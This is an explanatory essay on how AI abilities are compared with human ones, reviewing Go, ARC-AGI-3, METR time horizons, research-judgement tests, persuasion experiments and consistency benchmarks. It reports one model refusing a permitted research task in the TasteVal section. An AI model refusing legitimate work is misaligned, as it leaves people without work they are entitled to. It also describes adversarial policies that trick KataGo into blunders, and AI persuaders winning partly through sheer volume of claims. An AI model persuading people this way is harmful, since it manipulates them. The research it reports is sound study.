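Whether a machine beats everyone in a sample also depends on the sample's size. If scores follow a normal curve, the highest IQ among 100 randomly chosen people will be about 138 on average, and the highest among 10,000 will be about 158. A machine that beat everyone in the small group might lose to several people in the large one. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to calculate. They use the 99th percentile instead, and warn that even a representative sample is unlikely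 to include the full range of human ability.

Distance can be expressed in human standard deviations. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. On a mathematics competition where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On a test of visual puzzles, it was 1.02 below. The two results average 0.49, which makes the model look slightly better than people at both tasks, when it was much better at one and worse at the other. Morris and colleagues therefore also report the spread of a model's results, which they call its jaggedness.

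This method measures how far a machine's score is from the human average, in units of how much people differ from each other. Suppose people average 98 on a spelling test with a standard deviation of 1, and 40 on a physics test with a standard deviation of 20. A machine that scores 100 in spelling and 80 in physics is two standard deviations ahead on both, although it leads by 2 points on one and 40 on the other. If people can't do a task at all, their standard deviation is zero and the result is infinite. Morris and colleagues suggest capping every result at a limit such as 3, which prevents infinities but hides how far ahead the strongest systems are.

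### Two weightings, two winners

Even if everyone agrees on the tasks, the people and the conditions, the winner can depend on how we combine the scores. Suppose a machine and a person take three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 95 | 40 | 76.7 | 89.5 |
| Person | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

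With equal weights the person has the higher average, but if the third test counts for only a tenth of the total, the machine does. If the third test has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, the machine's average is 95 − 55w, which is higher than the person's when w is below about 0.27. Whether w should be 0.1 or 0.33 depends on how much we care about the third test, which we can't learn from the scores.

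We could also leave the scores uncombined and rank one system ahead of another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. This is called a partial order, because it can leave some pairs unranked. The machine and the person are unranked, since each scores higher on at least one test. But a second machine that scored 95, 95 and 85 would be ahead of the person. Its average lies between 85 and 95 whatever the weights, so we don't have to choose weights to rank it.

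*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) argues that comparison is more basic than measurement. If we can measure a property, we can compare any two things that have it. But we can sometimes compare things without being able to measure them, either because some pairs have no ranking or because there is no natural unit. Wang would allow a number only as a summary of comparisons. A system more intelligent than 70 per cent of the systems we have compared it with would have an "IQ" of 70, and this number would change whenever someone built new systems.

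Wang also thinks we often compare current skill when we should compare the ability to learn, which he identifies with intelligence. Suppose one program scores 90 on a test and never improves, while another scores 60 but gains 5 points with each day of practice. The second will be ahead after a week. Wang would call the first more skilled and the second more intelligent. He points out that the original IQ, mental age divided by actual age, was also a rate of progress. Current skill is a rough guide to how fast a person has learned, because people start life with similar abilities, but Wang agrees with Chollet that it is no guide for programs.

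A partial order is enough to define "superhuman". *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines it this way for games. A superhuman system must outperform a human player in at least one game and do no worse than that player in any other. Human experts must also agree that its strategy is not below average in any game. This last condition depends on human judgement, but the definition doesn't require converting scores from different games to a common scale.

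Under a strict partial order, however, one bad result is enough to prevent a ranking. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" allows a few losses, but it requires weights again. Suppose a machine beats people at 99 tasks out of 100 and loses at cooking. That sounds like virtually all. If we divide cooking into 50 tasks, such as baking bread and frying eggs, and the machine loses at each of them, it now wins only 99 out of 149, or 66 per cent. Counting tasks gives each one equal weight, so the result depends on how finely we divide them.

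### Elo ratings

For games, we can get a scale from wins and losses alone. Elo ratings, which chess organisations use, predict a player's average result against an opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A player rated 200 points above the opponent can expect to score about 0.76 per game, and one rated 400 points above can expect about 0.91.

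Unlike percentiles, these ratings measure how large the gap between two players is. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The predicted odds depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change them. The zero is therefore a convention, and a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400. The odds also apply only to the game. If one program beats another at chess ten times as often as it loses, we can't conclude that it is ten times better at planning.

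Elo ratings compare players who have played each other or are linked by common opponents. If chess programs played only each other, we could raise all their ratings by 500 points and still predict every result equally well, so somebody would have to decide how the programs' ratings line up with people's. Games against people can determine this only while people sometimes win or draw. Suppose a program wins 100 games out of 100 against a grandmaster. Ignoring draws, this would happen about 37 per cent of the time if the true gap were 800 points, and about 90 per cent of the time if it were 1,200. The match therefore shows that the program is much stronger, but is poor evidence of the size of the gap.

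### Indices of AI ability

Benchmarks can be treated rather like opponents. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, so students who sat different exams can still appear on one scale. A common version is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the test-taker's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this research organisation uses such a model for its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, describes it as stitching benchmarks together, so that researchers can compare models released years apart even if no single benchmark covers them all.

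The gaps between models on such a scale depend on the shape of the curve. If a is 1 and D is 0, abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give scores of 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent. A rise from 50 to 73 per cent therefore counts as the same improvement as a rise from 88 to 95. Another S-shaped curve might fit the results about as well but give different gaps.

The zero and the unit are conventions here too. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values of the index are meaningless by themselves. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, but could have chosen any other two numbers. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a similar number for each model to track the price of AI services. It also calls its zero and unit arbitrary, and notes that neither affects its price index.

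In theory, a gain of 10 points on Epoch AI's index should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but equal gains on the index don't correspond to equal gains on other scales. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. At that rate, if scores rose by 10 points a year, they would follow a straight line on the index while the time horizon quadrupled every year. Both graphs could be accurate, but we couldn't tell from either whether intelligence itself was growing steadily or accelerating.

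To mark "human level" on such an index, someone has to choose which people to test and which benchmarks to give them. Suppose most people solve 95 per cent of a set of visual puzzles and 30 per cent of a set of physics questions, while a model solves 30 per cent of the puzzles and 95 per cent of the physics questions. People then rank above the model on the puzzles and below it on the physics questions, and a single number for each can't show both results.

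### How horsepower stopped depending on horses

A unit based on a living creature can later be defined without reference to it. In the eighteenth century, the engineer James Watt wanted to tell customers how many horses a steam engine could replace. He estimated that a mill horse pulled with a force of 180 pounds as it walked round a circle with a radius of 12 feet, 144 times an hour. That is about 181 feet a minute, and multiplying by the force gives about 32,600 foot-pounds a minute. Watt rounded this up to 33,000, which is about 746 watts.

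A 100-horsepower engine would still have 100 horsepower if breeders doubled the strength of every horse. Watt used a horse to set the size of the unit, but horsepower measures the rate of work, and work is force multiplied by distance, whatever supplies the force. An IQ score, by contrast, depends on how well other people do.

The time horizon measures models against human workers, much as horsepower first measured engines against mill horses. Its unit is hours of skilled human labor, so if people got better tools and did every task in half the time, a model's time horizon would halve without any change in the model. To make the unit absolute, we would need a counterpart to physical work, which allows horsepower to be defined without reference to a horse.

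For arithmetic, we could count steps instead of comparing a machine with a clerk. Long multiplication of two ten-digit numbers, for example, takes 100 single-digit multiplications. But nobody knows of a step common to multiplying numbers, diagnosing an illness and proving a theorem. All three use energy and bits of information, but someone still has to choose the goal that makes that energy and information useful.

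### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they see no correct way to sort and weigh the countless possible goals and environments. They argue that if one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible formula will give a very different result.

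They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines abilities and weaknesses in ways that people seldom do. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others. Schneider warns that we might be caught off guard if we don't expect a machine to surpass us until one resembles a normal person.

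Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI system has the broad abilities that usually go with such a score in people. They also conclude that a system can make an absurd mistake and still be intelligent. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier will label it as something else. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody thinks these show that people lack intelligence.

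Their case against a single scale is weaker when we compare AI models with each other. They say a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated, but benchmark scores correlate strongly among models, at 0.79 on average in Zhu's data. A strong model will therefore rank above a weak one under most reasonable weightings. These correlations don't justify using a single scale to compare models with people, because abilities can be correlated within each group and still form different patterns in the two groups. The objection is therefore strongest when we call a model "superhuman", which compares it with people.

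The AI researcher Togelius (2023), in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, asks what kind of quantity intelligence might be. If it is like mass, a system can have any amount of it, and the amount doesn't depend on who measures it. If it is like a processor's speed in instructions per second, the same number can mean different things on different machines. It could also be like travelling at speed, which requires a direction, so going north rules out going south. Pinker's basketball teams fit this last analogy, since a strategy that helps a team win would be bad for a team trying to lose.

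Other analogies have several dimensions. A colour is a mixture of red, green and blue, each of which has a maximum. A volume is a product of lengths that can grow without limit. If intelligence were like volume, we would multiply the three test scores from the earlier example instead of averaging them. The person would then lead by 512,000 to 361,000, and a machine that scored 0 on one test would have no intelligence. Intelligence could also be like funniness. People roughly agree that some jokes are funnier than others, but it is hard to imagine a joke ten times as funny as the best one they know.

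Togelius doesn't think we can choose between these analogies without a better definition of intelligence. He complains that people who argue about AI often assume intelligence resembles mass, without giving a reason.

### Can a machine be superintelligent without a scale?

In his second exchange with Aaronson, published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker accepts that g is useful for studying differences between people, but compares it to an athlete's overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers also tend to be good at fencing and shooting, he argues, but that correlation doesn't explain how bodies work, and we can't build a "superathlete" by extrapolating the score. He adds that if superintelligence just meant a very high IQ, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

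Pinker also compares superintelligence to the powers of Superman. We would recognise someone who had flight, X-ray vision and great strength, but no single thing called "superpower" produces them all. Machines that fly and machines that take X-rays use different technologies, and he expects the same of machines that outdo people at different mental tasks.

Aaronson replies that someone in the nineteenth century could have said this about the computer. One device now lets us talk to friends, play music and do difficult sums, though these seem to have nothing in common. He also sees no reason why the human brain should be near the limit of what physics allows, since the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy restricted its size.

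Aaronson describes superintelligence in two ways, and only one requires a scale. He imagines a being that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. This compares the sizes of two gaps, so it requires at least an interval scale. He also asks what happens when machines "can do everything important that we can do, much better than we can". This only requires comparing machines and people one task at a time, as in a partial order. "Much better" could mean fewer errors on one task and a faster solution on another.

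Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar reply in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another supplement to their book. They agree that intelligence isn't a simple scalar quantity, and that more of it may not always bring more power. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still far outperform chimpanzees. They think AI could gain a similar lead over people.

This answers the claim that superintelligence makes no sense without a scale. If one side wins by a wide margin on nearly every task anyone cares about, all reasonable weightings of the tasks put that side ahead. The argument doesn't show that AI will reach that position, and it doesn't settle close cases, where each side wins some important tasks. Pinker could still be right that the abilities have no common cause, because we can observe that a machine wins at every task without knowing why.

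### Score, time and energy

Physical measurements don't necessarily make close cases easier. Suppose two AI systems each attempt the same 100 engineering problems, and we measure how long they take and how much energy they use:

| | Problems solved | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 10 hours | 2 megajoules |
| System B | 80 | 2 hours | 8 megajoules |

An engineer solves 85 of the problems in 40 hours. If her brain runs on 20 watts, it uses about 2.9 megajoules in that time. System A beats her on all three measures, so we can call it superhuman relative to her on this test without an overall scale. System B is faster than she is but solves fewer problems. It uses more energy than her brain but less than her whole body, which would use about 14 megajoules at 100 watts.

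The physical measures rank the two systems differently. Time and energy both have a true zero and a standard unit, so we can say exactly that B takes a fifth of the time and uses four times as much energy. A solves more problems per megajoule (45 against 10), but B solves more per hour (40 against 9). Multiplying energy by time gives a single physical quantity, on which B does better, with 16 megajoule-hours against 20. But no law of physics requires us to rank systems by this product instead of by energy alone, which favours A. A spacecraft with 3 megajoules left in its battery could run only A, and a repair crew that needed the answers within three hours could use only B.

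## How well do claims of superhuman performance hold up?

Researchers have compared AI systems with people at Go, reading, puzzle games, research and persuasion. Most of the results support a narrower claim than "superhuman" suggests, because they cover only particular tasks, people and conditions. Go is the simplest case because its rules determine the winner and nobody has to combine scores.

### The Go program that weaker players can beat

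KataGo, a freely available program, plays Go better than any human professional in ordinary games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

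The adversaries are weak against anyone but KataGo. KataGo beats strong human players, who beat the adversaries, which in turn beat KataGo. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle, because they give each player a single number. A win rate of 97 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 600 points, so ratings based on these games alone would put the adversaries far above KataGo, and any human who beat the adversaries would rank higher still.

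Wang and colleagues report that human experts used the adversarial programs' strategy, without a computer's help, to consistently beat superhuman Go programs. The adversarial programs also beat other strong programs that they had never trained against. The core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained on games against the adversarial programs.

KataGo is still superhuman against people who play ordinary Go. The stronger claim, that no human can beat it, is false.

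### Who were the people?

A person and a program can play Go against each other, but most benchmarks test them separately. Researchers therefore need a human baseline, which is the score of a group of people on the same test.

Early human baselines were often poorly measured. By the early 2020s, language models had overtaken the published human scores on two popular benchmarks of language understanding, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) argued that flaws in the benchmarks made the comparison unfair. On most SuperGLUE tasks, for instance, people had answered only a small sample of the questions given to the models. The results showed that models had passed a recorded score, which is a much weaker claim than that they understood language better than people.

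Reporting has remained patchy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers recruited them and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models with this standard and found noticeable differences.

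In a larger audit, *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images with text and finds that only 49 give a human baseline. Of these, one states a time limit and one states the screen resolution. Without these details, we can't tell whether a model that beats the baseline sees better than people or only had more time, since someone who glances at a chart will miss things they would find in a minute.

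### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 has one of the better documented human baselines. It is the latest benchmark in the series that Chollet began in order to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Test-takers play unfamiliar games on a grid of coloured squares, and nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score based on the number of moves. For each level of a game,

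level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves, an AI system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than the baseline. Only moves are counted, so thinking for longer does not itself lower the score.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This figure describes people as a group, since no one person solved them all, and it follows from how the foundation selected the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed it. The baseline for each level is the middle result among the people who finished it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Someone who finished only three of a game's five levels, each in exactly the baseline number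 of moves, would score 40 per cent on that game.

AI scores rose very quickly after the launch in March 2026:

| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | Same simple prompt for all models | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
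| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The setups differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember from earlier moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent score and describes the benchmark as saturated. Constantin (2026) objects in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the higher score depended on the harness. Faisal (2026) qualifies GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score in the same way in *ARC Prize 2026*.

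The foundation had good reason to worry about harnesses. In its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built for such games. On another game it scored 0 per cent both ways. A specialised harness can therefore contain some of its designers' understanding of the games, while the human players had no preparation. But a model has only the memory that its harness provides, whereas people bring their own. The score with a specialised harness fairly measures the model and harness together, but we can't credit all of it to the model.

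Even the standard score of 70.3 per cent is easy to misread as the share of games solved. It depends on both the levels finished and the number of moves taken. GPT-6.2 Astra would get that score if it finished every level with about 19 per cent more moves than the human baseline on each, or if it played most levels perfectly but failed to finish some of the last ones.

The result with the adapted harness supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra learns these games in about as few moves as a typical member of the public who finishes them, or fewer. Because the score is capped, we can't tell how many fewer. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an ARC Prize post reporting that the earlier GPT-6 Astra surpassed human performance on 96 per cent of levels. That figure must refer to the adapted run, since a model that did so well on the standard harness would have scored far above 62.7 per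 cent. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called the system impressive but said the key unknown was how robustly it can model new environments.

People were much cheaper, though. GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard harness cost $26,000 for 55 games. The foundation paid people $115 to $140 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. At those rates, paying one person to try 55 games would cost roughly $700 to $1,100.

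### Measuring ability in hours of human work

ARC-AGI-3 uses people to set a standard number of moves. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses them to set a scale of difficulty. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. People with the relevant expertise do each task, and the testers record how long it takes them.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
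3. The testers fit a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises.
4. The human time at which the curve passes 50 per cent is the model's time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons are now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

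Human working time gives this scale a real zero and a unit, which IQ and most indices of AI ability lack. A 20-hour horizon is twice as long as a 10-hour one, but it doesn't necessarily indicate twice the ability, since a 20-hour task may need no more ability than a 10-hour one if it just contains twice as many easy steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every available measure has this kind of problem, because each tracks something related to AI capability but not identical to it.

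A horizon of 27 hours also doesn't show that a model beats people at 27-hour tasks. That depends on how often people succeed at them. A model that completes half of them is ahead if skilled people complete 40 per cent, but well behind if they complete 90 per cent. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR's calculation takes human times only from successful attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because tasks that people often fail are harder than the successful times suggest.

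People also differ in speed. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable, since it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

The longest tasks have the weakest human data. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that testers more often had to estimate the human times for long tasks instead of measuring them. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was then about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Getting better data by testing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars,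 according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

The horizon also leaves out reliability. Suppose a model has a 27-hour horizon and its success rate follows the curve

success rate = 1 / (1 + t/27)

where t is the human time in hours. The model would succeed at 75 per cent of 9-hour tasks and 90 per cent of 3-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes. The real curve may be steeper or flatter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

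METR's tasks are less messy than most paid work, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Their results also drop substantially when testers judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. In the November update, models also did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

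Kinniment and colleagues also compared models with people directly, and found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks. This supports a claim of human-level or better performance on those tasks, which the time horizon alone can't do.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is designed to test how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from the results, which depends partly on judgement. It tests this separately from how well they write code. In each test, a "researcher", who may be a person or a model, describes experiments. A separate AI model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports what happened. Human and AI researchers each get up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor, and up to 120 hours in total.

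The eight tasks all involve parts of AI development, such as selecting training data. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant research beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

The main measure compares how much computing the best expert and a model each need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 on seven of the eight tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn left out the eighth task because the model refused to do it. At that average, it would match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with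 $9,123 for an expert.

Comparing the model's average over six runs with the best of several experts makes the test harder for the model, but other conditions favour it. The experts couldn't use AI to help design experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now would. The tasks also came with a quick, accurate score, which real research seldom provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted this version, so we don't know how much their results would have fallen.

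An average multiplier above 1 also doesn't mean that the model was more efficient than the expert on every task. Jaffe and Sherburn use the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. A model ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would average about 2.2. They report that multipliers often differed between tasks by factors of ten or more, so the model may have been much less efficient than the expert on some tasks.

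None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72 per cent of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20 per cent adjusted a standard recipe and 8 per cent modified an existing component. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while the model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

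Opus 5.5 therefore used experiments more efficiently, on average, than the best of a few unaided experts on seven small research problems with clear scores. TasteVal doesn't test whether a researcher can choose a problem worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn also count as part of good research judgement.

### Out-arguing debate champions

Persuasion tasks have no correct answers, but researchers can measure how far people change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each participant then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, without being told which, and gave a new rating. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

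| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two studies, no individual's estimate was higher than the AI average. Forty-three debaters later practised against the AI models that had beaten them and returned to compete again, but still trailed by 4.1 points.

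AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The difference between the models and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the models' messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The limited models also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

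Which comparison is fairer depends on what we want to know. A political campaign choosing between AI and human debaters would care about the result at full speed, because AI would have its speed advantage in practice. If we want to know which chooses better arguments, the slower test is more informative, and it ended in a tie. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring speed separately from ability, which would keep both results.

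In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, 18 professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. But they normally talk to people, and here they had to type, and couldn't paste in prepared text or write while waiting for a reply.

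Most of the persuasion wore off. In conversations followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original conversation.

The study gives strong evidence that leading AI models are more persuasive than these debaters and canvassers in short text conversations with strangers, when each side works at its own speed. It doesn't cover speech, in-person meetings or advice from someone the listener already trusts.

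### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

These tests mostly reward high average performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in each family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or colours.

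Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times. They used the results to calculate the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

| | Single answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
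| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| People | 90.8%, on the original question in each family | Nobody tested this |

The top five models averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable, because a model fails a family if it makes one mistake in 16. If Opus 5.5's mistakes were spread at random, it would pass about 23 per cent of families. It passed 63 per cent because its mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

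These results don't show that people are more reliable than the models, because the people didn't take the same test. Four people answered the original question in each family once, with pen and paper and no time limit. They didn't answer the three variants or repeat any question. When scored on a single answer, 12 of the 18 models in the main comparison did better than the people.

On the stricter test, people could pass at most 90.8 per cent of families on average, because nobody can get all 16 answers right without getting the original question right. That limit could be higher if practice on the variants helped them. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 per cent is slightly above the limit, but its margin of error of about four points is larger than the gap. If human mistakes were independent, people would pass only about 21 per cent. The true figure probably lies well between these two figures, because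 someone who understands a question once will usually understand it again. For models that score below 90.8 per cent, we can't tell whether people would be more reliable.

The selection of questions also affects the comparison. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, which made the test harder for AI. They then kept only families whose original question at least three of the four people had answered correctly, which raised the human score. Across all 315 original questions they considered, people were right 80.3 per cent of the time.

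People and models differ more clearly in the kinds of mistakes they make than in how many they make. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this combination of strengths and weaknesses strange intelligence. A high average can therefore hide weaknesses that people don't share, though these results don't show that people are more reliable overall.

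### Do isolated failures matter?

A few odd mistakes don't prove that a system is worse than a person, because people make them too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a treaty for an event that never happened, three named a real treaty. If their mistakes do equal harm, a program that misses 1 diagnosis in 100 is better at diagnosis than a doctor who misses 3, even if no doctor would make the program's mistake.

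This defence works if nobody can choose when the failure happens. Suppose KataGo's fatal positions arise by chance in one ordinary game out of 10,000. They would hardly affect its results in a tournament where nobody knew about them. But an opponent who knows how to reach those positions can do so, and beat KataGo, in almost every game. Its average result against ordinary players is therefore a poor guide to its results against someone looking for its weaknesses.

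Shared failures can be a problem even without an opponent. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions in that family produced only 11 failures in total. A second model asked to check the first would often have repeated the mistake. People can also share mistakes, as the treaty question shows, so a second person isn't always a reliable check either.

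The Go experiment was also a harder test for KataGo than any normal match is for a person. Wang and colleagues could train their adversaries against a program that didn't change between games. Nobody can train against a human professional this way, so we don't know how many weaknesses doing so would reveal. But a professional who lost twice to the same trick would watch for it in the third game. KataGo would keep losing to it until someone retrained it, and even the versions that Wang and colleagues trained against the trick kept the underlying weakness.

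## What would it take to replicate human cognition?

KataGo beats professionals at Go without playing the way they do. Whether such a machine has replicated a human ability depends on whether it must reproduce people's results, their method, or the physical activity of their brains.

Suppose a child multiplies 38 by 7. She works out that 7 × 8 is 56, writes down the 6 and carries the 5. She then adds the 5 to 7 × 3 to get 26, which makes the answer 266. She takes longer over bigger numbers and sometimes forgets to carry. A calculator reproduces her correct results. A program that carries digits as she does, slows down on the same problems and makes the same mistakes would reproduce her method. To reproduce her brain, we would have to simulate her neurons as she multiplies.

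| Target | What counts as success | What someone must specify first |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The machine does as well as certain people on certain tasks | The tasks, the people and the conditions |
| Method | The machine goes through the same steps, with the same pattern of errors and delays | A theory of the steps, and how closely the machine must follow them |
| Brain | The simulated neurons behave like the real ones | Which physical details matter, and how much error is acceptable |

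We can say that a program matches people's results on particular tasks, such as multiplying as well as a ten-year-old, without defining intelligence. We need a definition to say that it matches human intelligence, because we have to decide which tasks intelligence covers. Copying the way people think requires a theory of how they do it, and copying a brain requires a physical description of it, but neither requires a definition of intelligence.

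Being superhuman also counts differently when we compare results than when we compare methods. A calculator that never makes a mistake gets better results than the child, but its lack of errors makes it a poor copy of her method.

### From physics to a thinking machine

A common argument for the possibility of replicating cognition starts from physics:

1. Cognition is a physical process in the brain.
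2. A computer can simulate any physical process.
3. A good enough simulation of cognition is itself cognition.
4. Therefore a computer can replicate human cognition.

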